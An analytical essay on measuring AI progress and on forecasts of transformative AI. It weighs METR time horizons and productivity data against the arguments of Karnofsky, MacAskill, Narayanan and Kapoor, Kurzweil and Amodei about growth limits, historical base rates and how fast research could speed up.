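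Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has spread especially fast. According to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 39 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The Internet had reached about 20 per cent after two years, and the personal computer about 20 per cent after three. But ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned, while a family that wanted a personal computer in 1982 had to buy one.

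Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. A firm can count as using AI even if only a few employees use it to draft emails.

### AI since 2019

The best evidence of a shrinking doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to finish tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to finish tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

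Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead combines many tests into one score. The table shows both measures for some leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | |
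| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 |

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year and the second by 17. The longer period includes the recent models, so the doubling time before 2024 must have been longer than 196 days.

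Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. This would lengthen the doubling time only slightly, from 89 days to about 93, because two years at the faster rate contain about eight doublings and a 20 per cent cut removes only a third of one. The choice of models and tasks affects the estimate more. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

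METR's tests have since become too easy. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra. It is therefore unclear whether the doubling time has kept shrinking during 2026. Even a reliable horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are easier to define and score than most office work.

Epoch's index has no such ceiling yet, and it shows one change of pace. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. The index's points are not a natural unit, however, so a steady rise doesn't show whether the underlying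 abilities are growing exponentially or faster.

Both measures are consistent with a one-time increase around 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason through a problem before answering. They are also consistent with continuing acceleration, since the faster period has lasted less than three years. As with chips, rapid progress has depended on rapidly growing effort. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. The effort can't keep growing at the same rate once it takes up a large share of the economy.

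### Fast fields in a slow economy

Economy-wide productivity growth is a weighted average of growth in each industry, so a small industry can improve very quickly without changing the average much. The Cato Institute reports that industries producing information technology made up only 2.5 per cent of American output after the war, yet accounted for most TFP growth after the slowdown of the 1970s. If an industry of that size improved its productivity by 20 per cent a year and every other industry did not improve, economy-wide productivity would grow by about 0.5 per cent a year.

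Technological progress in a field can also shrink its share of the economy, because as goods become cheaper to make, people spend less of their income on them unless they buy many more. In *U.S. Productivity Growth* (2021), Gordon finds that productivity growth in manufacturing never slowed after the war and was extraordinarily fast from 1996 to 2004. Meanwhile, manufacturing's share of the economy fell from 30 to 10 per cent. In the rest of the economy, labour productivity growth dropped from 2.95 per cent a year in 1948–72 to 1.29 per cent in 1972–96.

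Tasks that improve slowly also limit the gains from tasks that improve quickly. Gordon's example is a driverless delivery truck, which still needs someone to carry the parcel to the door. Suppose AI did a fifth of all work instantly and for free. People could spend the time saved on the other four-fifths, so output would rise by at most a quarter. Spread over ten years, that would add at most 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is large by recent standards but far below the rate at which AI models are improving.

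Delays add to the gap. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) applies the joke to AI. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the economist Chad Syverson explains how a new technology can at first make productivity look worse. A company pays staff to retrain and reorganize its work, but the accounts record only the cost. Measured productivity first falls below actual productivity, then rises above it once the new methods raise output. The first stage can last more than a decade. This makes the theory hard to test, because we would expect years of slow growth whether or not AI is valuable.

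American labour productivity growth has risen from about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s to 2.2 per cent since mid-2022, by Syverson's estimate, but is still below the nearly 3 per cent of 1995–2004. He doubts that AI started the improvement, because investment in AI was still small when it began. Productivity growth has risen more on average in industries that use more AI, but the difference could be due to chance. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests another possible cause, that firms were cutting surplus working hours after a downturn. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) expect generative AI to raise productivity growth in future. They find suggestive evidence that it is both a technology with uses throughout the economy and a new method of invention.

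Gordon has a bet on the outcome with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects AI to bring a productivity boom. Under the terms quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if American labour productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. He is ahead, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth at 2.2 per cent a year for 2019–25. Gordon would win only if growth averaged less than about 1.2 per cent a year from 2026 to 2029. It was an annualised 0.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), but quarterly figures are erratic. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson wants to see several more periods of sustained growth before he calls it a trend.

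## What an unusual present implies for forecasts of transformative AI

By most measures, growth rates have not risen steadily since 1870, so a forecast of radical change can't simply extend a recent trend. Holden Karnofsky still thinks the present is strange enough to make such forecasts worth taking seriously. In 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, he wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He says little about AI in the early essays, where he argues that economic growth that seems ordinary is already abnormal, before discussing transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did.

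### Two per cent for 8,200 years

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* plots world output on two charts. The first starts in 1950 and shows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so readers expect growth to continue at a similar rate. The second starts in 5000 BC and turns almost vertical at the end. Growth of a few per cent a year is only a couple of centuries old, and Karnofsky argues that it can't last another 10,000 years.

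His reason is a piece of arithmetic. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 1.02 times as large after one year, 1.02² times after two, and so on. After 8,200 years, the total is

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times the original. The Milky Way contains about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, if we take a high estimate of its mass and assume that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's.

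Karnofsky chose 2 per cent because it is roughly the growth rate of the richest countries. The table shows how long it would take to reach the same multiple at other rates.

| Growth | Doubling time | Years until output is 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 16,300 |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,200 |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 5,500 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 620 |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 234 |
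| Doubling every month | 1 month | 20 |

The real limit would probably come much sooner. Even at the speed of light, travellers could reach only the stars within 8,200 light years, a small part of the galaxy. Energy would run short before atoms did. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or about tenfold every century. At that rate, people would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years, and the output of 100 billion similar stars 1,100 years after that.

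Some readers objected that an economy can become more valuable without using more matter. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with deliberately extravagant assumptions. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as a year of today's world output, and every atom in the galaxy became a person who enjoyed a year of such seconds. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would still pass that total in 9,150 years. (He puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only a little over a century earlier.) For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better. In a comment on a forum copy of *This Can't Go On*, David Manheim cited his paper with Anders Sandberg, which argues for more fundamental limits to growth.

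Karnofsky concedes that he hasn't proved endless growth impossible. But he asks why anyone would expect a two-century-old trend to last another hundred centuries, and that question is hard to answer.

We can infer much less from the arithmetic about how or when present growth will end. Karnofsky describes three possibilities: growth could fade away (stagnation), speed up until it hits the limits (explosion), or stop because of a catastrophe (collapse). Any of these could begin at any time in the next 82 centuries. If each century were equally likely, the chance of one beginning this century would be 1.2 per cent. Under Gott's principle, which treats the present as a random moment in a thing's life, a pattern already 200 years old has a one in three chance of ending within the next 100 years. Both figures are compatible with Karnofsky's arithmetic, and both include stagnation and collapse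 as well as explosion.

He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run. For most of history, growth sped up as the world economy got larger. But annual growth in world output has fallen from around 6 per cent in the mid-1960s to around 3 per cent now, even though the economy has doubled about three times since then.

Karnofsky makes a similar case for science, with weaker evidence. Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that reference books may be biased towards the recent past, but he still thinks the overall impression is right, partly because economic growth shows a similar pattern.

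### A timeline of the galaxy

Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, also presents a timeline of the Milky Way that extends into a future when humans or their machines might settle it. He allows about 1.4 billion years for them to reach its outer edge, based on the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and thinks this is far too long. On such a scale, the first computers and the first interstellar settlements would appear at practically the same moment, and people alive today would be at the start of the galaxy's settlement. Karnofsky expects readers to think that delusions of grandeur are a likelier explanation for believing we live at such a time, and the same thought kept him sceptical for years.

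Karnofsky answers that the alternatives are strange too. Someone who thinks people will begin settling the galaxy in 500 years, or even 100,000, still believes that we live extremely early in the history of a galactic civilization. Others might say that settlement will never happen, perhaps because it is impossible, nobody will want it, or humans will die out first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent, but he thinks that ruling out settlement altogether would take extraordinary confidence about technology or human choices. He also finds it odd that the galaxy appears empty if settling it is feasible, and he favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare.

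He points out that the difference between his own view and the 100,000-year view is too small to fill a single pixel of the timeline. If a chart 1,000 pixels wide covers 15 billion years, each pixel covers 15 million years. This supports his claim that the slower view is just as strange as his. But it also means the timeline gives no reason to expect the change in 2050 rather than the year 100,000, which is the difference that matters to anyone making plans now.

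Karnofsky rejected a logarithmic scale because he wanted to show how few years out of the total might be the most important. Comparing durations calls for a linear scale. He says the chart would look least strange if it measured each event's distance from the year 2100, but that axis would presuppose his conclusion.

Karnofsky draws the opposite lesson from the timeline to Carl Sagan's. He quotes a passage in which Ann Druyan and Sagan take a lesson in humility from a photograph of the Earth as a tiny dot. He replies that a galaxy-spanning civilization may begin on that dot, so some of what people do there could matter more than anything ever will again.

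### From "not normal" to "soon"

An unusual present can support a forecast of transformative AI weakly, as a reason not to assume that the world will stay roughly as it is, or more strongly, as evidence that a transformation will happen this century.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky defends the weaker use against readers who told him, in effect, that the topic could wait a few thousand years. He tries to see the present as an observer billions of years old would. To such an observer, cars and skyscrapers would be recent oddities, and two centuries of steady growth would be no reason to expect more. Karnofsky hopes this will make people "more open to strange future possibilities". Bostrom used his Earth-year in the same way.

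It is reasonable to keep an open mind about strange futures when the present is itself unusual. Someone who rejects a forecast only because nothing like it has happened in living memory is relying on a very short sample. But the same reasoning applies to every strange future, including a nuclear war, a long stagnation, or a technology that nobody has thought of, so it doesn't favor transformative AI over the others.

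The unusual features of the present are evidence that transformative AI is near only if they are more likely when it is near than when it is far away. Two centuries of fast growth don't meet that condition, because they would look the same in 2026 whether transformative AI arrived in 2040 or in 2740. Evidence about AI itself, such as how quickly its abilities are improving, meets it more easily.

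In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, based on research about AI. He mostly used history for the weaker purpose of arguing that these forecasts don't need an exceptionally high standard of proof. How high the standard should be depends on the probability someone starts with, which depends on how they count the past.

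### Years or births

Suppose we know only that two transitions, to farming and to industry, have transformed human life, and we want a starting probability for a third this century. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Two transitions in that time is a rate of about 1 in 1,500 per century.

We could count births instead. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organization, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. At roughly 130 million births a year, this century will see about 13 billion. The expected number of transitions is then

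2 ÷ 117 billion × 13 billion ≈ 0.2

which gives about a 20 per cent chance of at least one. The same two events now produce a probability about 300 times as high.

| Clock | Past transitions | Past total | This century | Chance this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 2 | 300,000 | 100 | 0.07% |
| Years since the first farms | 1 | 12,000 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Births | 2 | 117 billion | 13 billion | 20% |
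| Years of human life | 2 | About 3 trillion | About 0.9 trillion | 45% |

The last row assumes that people born so far have lived 26 years on average, which is a guess. All four rows are illustrations, not forecasts. With only two past events, random variation alone would allow anything from about 3 to 55 per cent on the births clock. Counting language or the control of fire as a third transition would raise the figures. The calculation also provides no evidence that the next transition would come from AI.

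Of the ways to measure historical time, calendar years are the hardest to defend, because they treat a century with 5 million people as just as likely to produce a transition as one with 8 billion, although people have to invent whatever causes the transition. Counting births avoids this problem but gives a baby who died in its first week as much weight as an inventor who lived to 80. Counting years of life partly corrects for that.

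On a good clock, past transitions should be fairly evenly spaced. The gap between farming and industry was about 24 times shorter than the one before farming when measured in years, but about ten times longer when measured in births. On the Bureau's estimates, some 9 billion people were born before 8000 BC and nearly 90 billion between then and 1750. So the transitions are more evenly spaced in births than in years, but the gaps get longer instead of shorter. Only about 20 billion people have been born since 1750, so if the next transition also takes about 90 billion births, it is more than five centuries away.

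The early birth figures are very rough, and people were not the only cause of historical change. Farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate mattered too. The births clock is still the better of the two because it at least reflects a plausible cause. The 0.07 per cent figure therefore looks much too low, although this doesn't show that 20 per cent is reliable.

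For a forecast about AI in particular, the obvious thing to count is effort spent on AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky summarizes an Open Philanthropy report that did this to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, might arrive. The report uses almost no information except how long and how hard people had tried to build AGI, and that they hadn't yet succeeded.

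One method of forecasting AGI builds on an old puzzle about the sunrise. If someone has seen the sun rise on *N* days out of *N*, and knows nothing else about the universe, a standard rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (*N* + 2) that it won't rise tomorrow. The method treats each year without AGI as a sunrise. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a field of research, there had been 65 such years by 2021, and the rule gives a 1 in 67 chance of AGI in the next year and a 54 per cent chance by 2100. If the count starts with the first civilizations 10,000 years ago, the chance by 2100 falls to 0.8 per cent.

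The simple rule overestimates the chance of AI, because it implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. Assuming a 1 in 300 chance in 1956 lowers the estimate for 2100 from 54 to 18 per cent. With a more elaborate version of the method, the report's best guesses were 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent for 2100.

The start date matters much less if we count researchers' time or computing power instead of years. Nearly all of both is recent, so the coming decades will contain a large share of the total even if the count begins 10,000 years ago. Karnofsky concludes that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few. That seems right, though the method can't show that the effort still needed is of the same order of magnitude as the effort already made.

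He also rejects the complaint that people have always said human-level AI was just around the corner. A review of past forecasts found one main peak of such optimism, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts seem to have seen human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

### The most influential time in history

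The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that this is probably false. He defines the influence of a time as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them for later. He asks whether people today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

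If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. Even with only a hundred trillion to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. To raise that chance to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if the person were among that million than if they were not. MacAskill compares this with a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, which provides a factor of about three. The case for living at the hinge of history consists mostly of informal arguments, and he doubts that they provide evidence millions of times stronger than such a trial.

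Unlikely things happen constantly. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but if someone deals the cards in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should similarly suspect their own reasoning. Present events are easier to notice than past or future ones. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

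One reply is that we aren't randomly chosen people, because we know that we live early. Karnofsky argues that if humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive near the beginning have an unusually good chance of shaping what follows. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the million most influential people are all among the 117 billion born so far, then a random person from those 117 billion has about a one in a million chance of being one of the million, nearly a trillion times higher than MacAskill's lower figure. MacAskill could fairly answer that choosing 10 per cent assumes much of what is in dispute.

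The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection when MacAskill first published the argument online. Ord preferred a starting point like the sunrise rule, which gives early periods more weight, to spreading the probability evenly over all future time. For the next century, that rule gives about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, or about 1 in 100 after 100 centuries of civilization. MacAskill later added a note to the original post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), calling his argument from prior probabilities "very poorly stated" and directing readers to the revised version. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that the revised definition of influence is still ambiguous and criticizes both of MacAskill's main arguments.

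The other main argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to pass money on to us, since nobody then knew about asteroid impacts or could have prevented one. People in future centuries may be better placed than we are for the same reason. Money invested at a real return of 5 per cent would also be worth 17,000 times as much after 200 years.

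Karnofsky's arithmetic about growth is a possible counterargument because it implies that the present pace of change is temporary. According to Ben Snodin's *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill has some sympathy with this argument but answers that it only places the most important time somewhere in the next few thousand years. The argument for transformative AI has the same gap, since a limit on growth thousands of years away makes the whole era special without singling out the present century.

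Karnofsky starts with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that any given century is the most important one for launching a galactic civilization, because he thinks people might well launch one within the next 1,000 centuries. He puts the probability for this century at 15 to 30 per cent and accepts that other evidence has to account for the difference. To reach 20 per cent, that evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 250, far less than the millions that MacAskill's starting point requires.

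AI could change the world as much as industry did and still be followed by ten larger changes. This century would then be transformative without being the most influential. Eden reports a similar view from the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that evolution is accelerating and may produce superintelligence but sees no reason to think this step would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier ones. MacAskill's tiny probabilities therefore count against claims that AI will make this century the most influential, but they provide little evidence about whether machines will be able to do most human work by 2060.

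### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look to a much more recent past, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed society profoundly, so they accept that AI's effects may be very large, but they expect the changes to take decades and people to remain in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organizations can change. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after they rearranged whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also point out that the fast spread of generative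 AI is a poor guide to how much people use it, since it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American working hours in August 2024.

Karnofsky looks back over thousands of years, during which economic growth became much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor look at the period since industrialization and find that even the most important technologies took decades to spread and left growth in the leading economies at a few per cent a year. Which comparison is better depends on whether AI will remain a tool that people must learn to use or become able to replace them. A sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of its own adoption, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that some delays don't come from a shortage of intelligence, since clinical trials take time, regulators need evidence, and companies learn about failures partly by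 using a product.

In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter after the essay and presented its position as a general framework for thinking about AI. Later that year they wrote a joint article with *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years and soon becoming superintelligent. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Much of what remains is about whether strong AGI can arrive soon, which can't be inferred from the history of electricity.

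### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest mainly on beliefs about history and technological change, not on technical knowledge. They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics. Each camp has to decide whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace obstacles. Progress stagnates if obstacles grow faster than innovations, stays steady if both grow at the same rate, and accelerates towards a singularity if innovations grow faster.

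The starting probability for a forecast of transformative AI depends on whether history is measured in years or births. Two people can agree on every date in human history, yet the one who counts years can start from 0.07 per cent and the one who counts births from 20 per cent. To reach even odds, the first needs evidence about AI strong enough to multiply the odds by about 1,500, while the second needs only a factor of 4. They could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results without either making an arithmetic mistake.

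Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that such questions may never be fully answerable. People can observe whether AI does research without human help, whether firms reorganize around it, and whether economic growth rises. Enough evidence of that kind should outweigh even a very low starting probability.

Fisher and Severini also warn that expert surveys may reflect the same beliefs about history, less visibly. This matters for Bostrom, who took his dates for human-level AI from surveys instead of from a curve. In the more recent of the surveys he used in *Superintelligence*, only 31 per cent of those invited replied. About 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the polls. People who attend such conferences may already expect rapid progress, perhaps because they have read Vinge or Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini make this bias plausible but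 don't measure how much it changed the answers.

Skeptics make historical assumptions too. In 2005 Modis fitted a logistic curve to the spread of the internet in the United States and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Use has since passed 90 per cent. He had warned that new data might change the curve, but his forecast shows how easily someone who expects growth to level off can set the limit too low.

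Fisher and Severini's last concern is that believing in rapid transformation can help bring it about. If companies and governments think AGI is inevitable and will give a great advantage to whoever builds it first, they have a strong reason to race for it. The money and effort they put in could then make AGI arrive sooner.

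## Forecasts that pack a century of progress into a decade

Some writers who expect transformative AI also estimate how much progress it will bring. As Sagan did with the past, they compress a long stretch of the future into a short one. They measure progress in years at a reference rate, where one year of progress is the amount people make in a calendar year at the pace of a stated date. At three times the reference rate, four calendar years contain 12 years of progress.

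The unit is easy to picture, but it assumes that the pace of progress can be measured. Its meaning also depends on the reference pace. Kurzweil uses the pace of all technology around 2000, while the newest figures are based on one AI company's test scores from 2024 and 2025.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade.

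The total depends on how we count within each decade. If every decade runs at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is

(10 ÷ ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil seems to have counted in the first way, because he also expects a century of progress in 25 calendar years. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress in that time, whereas smooth growth would take about 30 years to reach 100.

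The doubling time matters much more than the method of counting. If the rate doubled every 20 years rather than every ten, smooth growth would produce about 900 years of progress this century instead of 14,800. Kurzweil bases his ten-year doubling time on how often "paradigm shifts" have occurred, and his list of shifts has the same problems as any other list of milestones.

According to *Ray Kurzweil*, Long Now's summary of a talk he gave, the next hundred years will bring changes equal to those of the last 20,000 years. This is a much smaller claim than 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil estimates that the whole twentieth century was worth only about 25 years at that rate, and earlier centuries far less, so the last 20,000 calendar years contain nowhere near that much progress.

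*Reinventing humanity*, a later essay by Kurzweil, gives nearer dates, predicting 20 years of progress by 2014 and another 20 in the seven years after that. Bess read such figures as intervals that keep halving, but they also fit a rate of progress that doubles every decade. At that rate, each of the two periods would bring about 24 years of progress, and the next 24 would take nearly five years, rather than the three and a half that halving implies.

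By 2026, smooth growth would have produced about 73 years of progress since 2000, and the pace would be six times what it was in 2000. Kurzweil doesn't supply a measure of general progress that could confirm this. The obvious candidate is total factor productivity, which grew by about 22 per cent in the United States between 2000 and 2025, according to official figures. At the rate of the 1990s, that growth would have taken the same 25 years, rather than 73. At six times the pace of the 1990s, productivity would now be growing by more than 5 per cent a year.

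Kurzweil could answer that productivity statistics miss much of what computers do. He could also point to computing, where progress has been far faster, but then his claim would be about computing and not about technology as a whole.

Kurzweil's essay contains one prediction we can check. A Nobel laureate had told him that nobody would see self-replicating nanotechnology for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought this was a reasonable estimate at the rate of progress at the time, but said that a hundred years of progress would take 25 calendar years. That puts the technology in 2026, or around 2031 with smooth growth. Chemists have since made DNA structures that copy themselves in the laboratory, but nobody has built the free-ranging machines that people feared.

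### The compressed 21st century

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a smaller claim and argues for it in more detail. His forecast period begins when "powerful AI" exists. By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that biology and medicine would then advance in 5 to 10 years as far as human biologists alone would have taken them in 50 to 100. He expects much the same in neuroscience.

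Amodei thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His factor of ten comes from his judgement that, with more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

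Amodei rejects the idea that superhuman intelligence would transform the world within days. Cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, people and laws obstruct progress, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though both would be roughly a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments need a minimum number of rounds and each round takes time. If a treatment needs five rounds of six months each, nobody can finish it within a year, but thousands of treatments could go through their rounds at once.

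Amodei's examples don't all correspond to a century of progress. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, and he suggests that AI could help to reduce them by 95 per cent or more. At 2 per cent a year, they would fall by 87 per cent in a century and take 148 years to fall by 95 per cent. He also expects the human lifespan to double to 150, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He admits that most of that earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. Nobody could observe a lifespan of 150 within ten years, so researchers would have to rely on a biological marker of ageing. Amodei thinks finding a reliable one may be the most important step.

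He is less confident about progress outside science. Economies depend more on human choices, so he calls 20 per cent annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario". He also sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace.

### From more research to faster progress

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the claim to technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They begin with a compressed timeline in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happens in ten years. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They worry mainly that people wouldn't think any faster and so would have a tenth of the time for each decision.

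Their argument for expecting such a decade compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work, grows about 25-fold. A factor of 10 comes from models becoming cheaper to run at a given level of ability, and a factor of 2.5 from extra computing hardware. (MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster, which compares a yearly increase of 2,400 per cent with one of 4 per cent.)

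While AI does only a little research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once it does as much as people do, total effort grows almost as fast as AI effort. They think AI is fairly likely to reach that point within a decade or two. In their conservative scenario, AI effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (They later give the low end as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table.)

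A simplified calculation shows how much of that growth it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Suppose that doubling research effort doubles the speed of research, so the same discoveries take the same total work whether people spread it over a hundred years or ten. With effort growing at 4 per cent a year, the next century would contain about 1,340 years of work at the present level. To fit that into a decade, effort would have to average 134 times its present level. If it grew at a constant rate, it would end the decade at about 900 times its present level. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model requires an increase of at least 600-fold.

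Extra researchers often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number may bring much less than twice the progress. If doubling sped up research by only 41 per cent, the simplified calculation would require a 27,000-fold increase. That is still far below ten million, so this step has a large margin for error.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario adds a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the second, but the second improved the third by only 50 per cent, progress would jump and then fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chances of an accelerating loop are roughly even, but their conservative scenario doesn't depend on it.

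The argument holds only if ten million times as much thinking amounts to roughly ten million times as much research. This is its most doubtful part, because research also takes equipment, materials and time.

### What can't be hurried

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a million times faster than people and make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so he must be assuming that their experiments speed up as much as their thoughts.

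Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for cases where only part of a job gets faster. If a share *s* of the original time can't be shortened, and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

times faster. However large *k* becomes, the total can't exceed 1 ÷ *s*.

| Share that can't be sped up | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
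|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore needs *s* to be below 10 per cent, which is hard to achieve in medicine. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of them go on human trials, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast.

Amodei replies that trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs many patients to detect a small benefit, but about a ninth as many if the drug's effect is three times as large. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. He expects better drugs to take about a year from end to end, and many could go through trials at once.

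That last point matters because the formula limits how fast each project goes, not how many projects can run at once. But a long delay makes a large difference within a decade. Suppose AI immediately makes ten times as many good drugs ready for testing. If trials take six years, the first six years bring only the drugs already on their way, and the decade contains 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 years of progress. If trials take one year, it contains 91. Hospitals would also have to find staff and volunteers for the extra trials, and no trial can show within a year that a drug prevents a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

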